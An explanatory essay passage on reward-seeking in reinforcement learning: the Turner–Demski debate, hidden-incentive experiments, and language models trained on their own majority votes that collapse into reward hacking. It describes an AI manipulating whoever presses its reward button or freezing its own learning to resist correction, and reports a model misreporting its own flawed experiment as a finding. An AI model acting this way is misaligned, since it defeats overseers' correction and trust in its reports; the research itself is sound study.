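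Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which chooses its actions by predicted reward, and he added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. Even a network trained this way could learn to plan internally, and it might plan for reward.

Demski agreed that reinforcement learners do not, by definition, seek control of their reward. He saw the problem as a limit on what training can correct. Suppose one version of the AI cares about trash in the bin and another cares about the button being pressed. Whenever the two differ, the second earns at least as much reward, because the button delivers the reward. Rewards from the button therefore cannot teach the AI that caring about the button is a mistake. Trainers could add examples in which tampering with the circuitry goes unrewarded, but an AI could pass them all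 and still manipulate the person who presses the button.

Turner replied that both the timing and the content of rewards matter. If an AI comes to care about making diamonds before it knows anything about its training, there may be little reward-seeking in it for later rewards to strengthen. In the extreme case, it could learn how its training works and set its own learning rate to zero before the next update, after which no reward could change it. Demski doubted, with low confidence, that order matters this much in deep networks. He suspected that the competing tendencies are all present from the start and that each update has much the same effect whenever it comes. He thought this was more likely to be true of language models than of agents trained by reinforcement learning alone.

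Turner has since given up one part of his argument, the assumption that an agent would form other values before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one unprompted.

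## Experiments on systems that learn from or can influence their own evaluations

Turner and Demski disagreed about what training would produce in a capable AI. Simulations can test the narrower question of whether a system will learn to change its own data when doing so would raise its later scores.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built two small tests in which a learner can score well either in the intended way or by changing the data it will face next. They call the incentive to change the data hidden if the learner would not learn to follow it however long it trained, and revealed if it would. A hidden incentive still exists, so a designer who changes the training method can reveal it by accident.

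### Two tests for a hidden incentive

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step and tries to minimise its squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the right prediction is 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 on the next step. The first number has a variance of 1, so predicting 0.5 instead of 0 raises its expected squared error from 1 to 1.25. Doing so lowers the total error over the two steps if the second number's variance is above 0.25.

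The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the present step. But an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent's discount γ is 0, so it should consider only the present reward and defect, and it fails the test if it keeps cooperating.

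Plain training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner's own updates still favoured defecting. But a learner that cooperates with probability q earns (q − 1)/2 per step on average, so learners that happened to cooperate more scored higher, and the outer loop copied them. Treutlein and Hudson described the same mechanism for forecasters.

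Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step, using only one reward from each. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and its current reward reflects that earlier cooperation. To test this, they tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over an interval. It revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training therefore seems to have revealed the incentive both through rewards from several steps and through the link between a learner's current reward and its earlier cooperation.

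Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so the rewards it recorded for cooperating came largely from steps after it had cooperated (0 in the table), and the rewards for defecting came largely from steps after it had defected (−0.5). Its estimates for the two moves ended up nearly equal, although defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating whatever the previous move was.

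This agent drifted into cooperating because its estimates mixed up the effects of two different moves. The learners in the population cooperated because selection rewarded the effect of cooperating on later steps. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell the two cases apart.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

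The remedy did not work well in a toy model of news recommendation, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic and drove away users who disliked it. Some shift was therefore built in. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak learner may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

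### Training language models with and without a critic

More recent evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward may come thousands of words after the step that led to it.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of a partly written answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. In the version used in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), the model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Some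 versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a critic only replaced the group's average, its errors would add noise to the updates but wouldn't change the average update. Suppose it valued the problem at 0.9 instead of 0.25. Right answers would then have an advantage of 0.1 and wrong ones −0.9, each 0.65 lower than before. Lowering every answer's advantage by the same amount doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1.

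But a critic can also judge single steps by comparing its estimates before and after each one. A step that leads to an overrated position then gets credit for the critic's overestimate, as the robot's move to the storeroom did. With one-step targets, information about the final reward would also have to pass back through thousands of estimates, and small errors could add up as they did along the combination lock. PPO can reduce this problem by averaging over longer targets, as TD(λ) does, and at λ = 1 it uses the critic only as a baseline.

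GRPO avoids these errors but gives every step of an answer the same credit. It also learns nothing from a problem when all the answers get the same reward. With correct labels, this happened with 92 of the 256 problems in one batch that Wilson and colleagues analysed.

### When the model's own vote is the reward

GRPO removes bootstrapping from the value estimate, but the reward can still depend on the model's own judgement. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a language model grade its own answers and trained it to prefer the ones it had graded highest. They repeated this for several rounds, so each round of training also changed the model that graded answers in the next.

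In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote instead of a grade to train a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the answers that matched it. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three other sets from mathematics competitions.

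At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model that learned from the correct answers. On the third and hardest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of that model's final accuracy. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its reward suddenly rose. By then it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers agree.

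He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the tendency with a formula for a single problem. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimised the vote reward under this penalty, the new probability would be

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

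With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, or about 2.7. If that answer starts with probability 0.6, it rises to 0.80 and then 0.92. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.3, the correct answer falls to 0.15 and then 0.06. Real updates move only part of the way toward these values, but they have the same limit as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote.

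He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute without correct answers. One was the vote, and the other four were different measures of the model's confidence in the words it wrote. All five raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself. Votes and a measure called self-certainty failed most slowly, but training on votes still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings found.

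Other groups found similar results. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports collapse on two sets of problems with each of three rewards of this kind. In one case, the model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer because its other answers were also "0". In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on self-certainty eventually failed for every model, and training on votes failed for all but a small model specialised in mathematics. That model stayed stable with votes but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

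### How wrong votes can still improve a model

The formula for a single problem doesn't explain the early gains on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues found that training on votes sometimes turns wrong majorities into right ones, which it should not do if it only strengthens the answer a model already gives most often. They trained a four-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 134 hard problems that were almost entirely absent from its training data. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

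Their explanation is that all problems share the model's weights, so an update from one problem changes the answers to others. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution to the update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. The rest came from the other problems. In the first batch of 256, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, yet the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

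Wrong votes therefore do lasting harm only if their errors push the weights in a common direction. If they don't, the errors partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful signal grows with the number itself. The simplest case is a reward r that flips between 0 and 1 at random with probability ε. Its expected value is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

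Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε and leaves the correct advantage multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average update is 40% of its normal size but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between the update from each reward and the update from correct labels, after correcting for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Majority voting gave a cosine of 1, within error, on all five models they measured. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards also left it at about 1. But when they flipped 20% of the rewards by a fixed rule that favoured short answers, the cosine fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13.

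These measurements cover only short training. Over nine steps, the errors from voting added up slightly faster than expected by chance. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the accuracy of a single answer on a standard set of 500 problems by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on correct labels. It had raised the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for correct labels. So, consistent with the formula, training on votes mainly taught the model to give the answer it would previously have reached by voting on its first try, and only slightly improved the accuracy of the vote.

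The source of the gains is also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### What delayed the collapse

The most direct remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to choose a stopping point. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed the collapse, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. They could choose that third without knowing any correct answers by taking the problems on which the model's votes agreed most.

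They also computed all the votes once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels. Training was then stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on changing votes. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but gave a much weaker update in the right direction. The two results come from different models and measures, so fixed labels may be safe without always being as good as fresh votes.

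Small training sets helped too. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of training on sets of different sizes. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. It was stable even with 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the votes were wrong, and the model still improved on two competition sets. This is surprising because Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly. The likely reason is that the model soon settles on one answer for each problem, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops. With a large set, the model probably keeps meeting problems on which its answers still vary, and an easy way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

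*Co-rewarding* instead has the model answer rephrased versions of the same questions. Its method stayed stable where ordinary voting collapsed, and it usually outperformed voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones, or both sets together. The last comparison suggests that the benefit does not come only from having more questions.

### Drift without an attempt to change the target

Shafayat and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking because the reward rises while accuracy falls. The term does not imply that the model acted in order to change its evaluator. Training rewards an answer for agreeing with the current vote, not for making later votes easier to win. The votes change anyway because training updates the weights that produce them, as it did with the target in the two-state example.

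The experiment with fixed labels supports this account. Those labels contained the original model's mistakes, yet training on them was stable. Wrong labels were therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which also required labels that changed as the model changed.

A test for deliberate influence would need a choice like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model could give up some reward now to get an easier evaluation later. The voting experiments offer no such choice. But engineers could still create pressure to influence the evaluation by running many versions of the training and keeping the one with the highest vote reward. This outer loop would favour versions that had collapsed.

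### How well models judge their own work

A model can misjudge its own work even when its judgement isn't used in training. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran an experiment on other models but set their word limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then misread these failures as evidence of what the other models could do and reported them as a key finding.

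If a model favoured the same kind of answer on every problem and also supplied its own rewards, its errors would probably not cancel. The effect on a single update could be small. When Wilson and colleagues took rewards from a separate network that was trained to judge answers and had general preferences of this kind, the cosine was 0.98. But an error that always points the same way can add up over many updates.

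Self-evaluation may work better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. tested this with a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether its own solutions were correct and was rewarded according to these judgements. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own judge, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions went from solving over 60% of the puzzles to over 80%.

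It is harder to measure whether models can predict their own actions. The essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that they should learn to, because dealing with people requires modelling what those people expect. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the tests it recognised as artificial. The essay suggests that the model was acting out the story it expected. But those tests compared Gemini's behaviour with the kind of situation it thought it was in, not with any forecast of its own actions.

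There is better evidence about whether models can predict their own success, since agreement among a model's answers is in effect a forecast that they are right. Wilson and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems it solved only some of the time. Rewards based on the model's votes were wrong for 7.5% of answers, compared with 23.3% when they weighted the choice of answer by the model's self-certainty.

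He et al. used the same relationship to compare seven models. They trained each model on its own votes and counted the steps until less than 1% of its rewards were accurate. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, this took 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

Training on votes can make these forecasts worse. In the four-billion-parameter model that Wilson and colleagues trained, the share of answers that agreed with the vote started 9 percentage points above the share that were correct. That gap grew to 15 points when the model trained on its votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 when it trained on correct labels.
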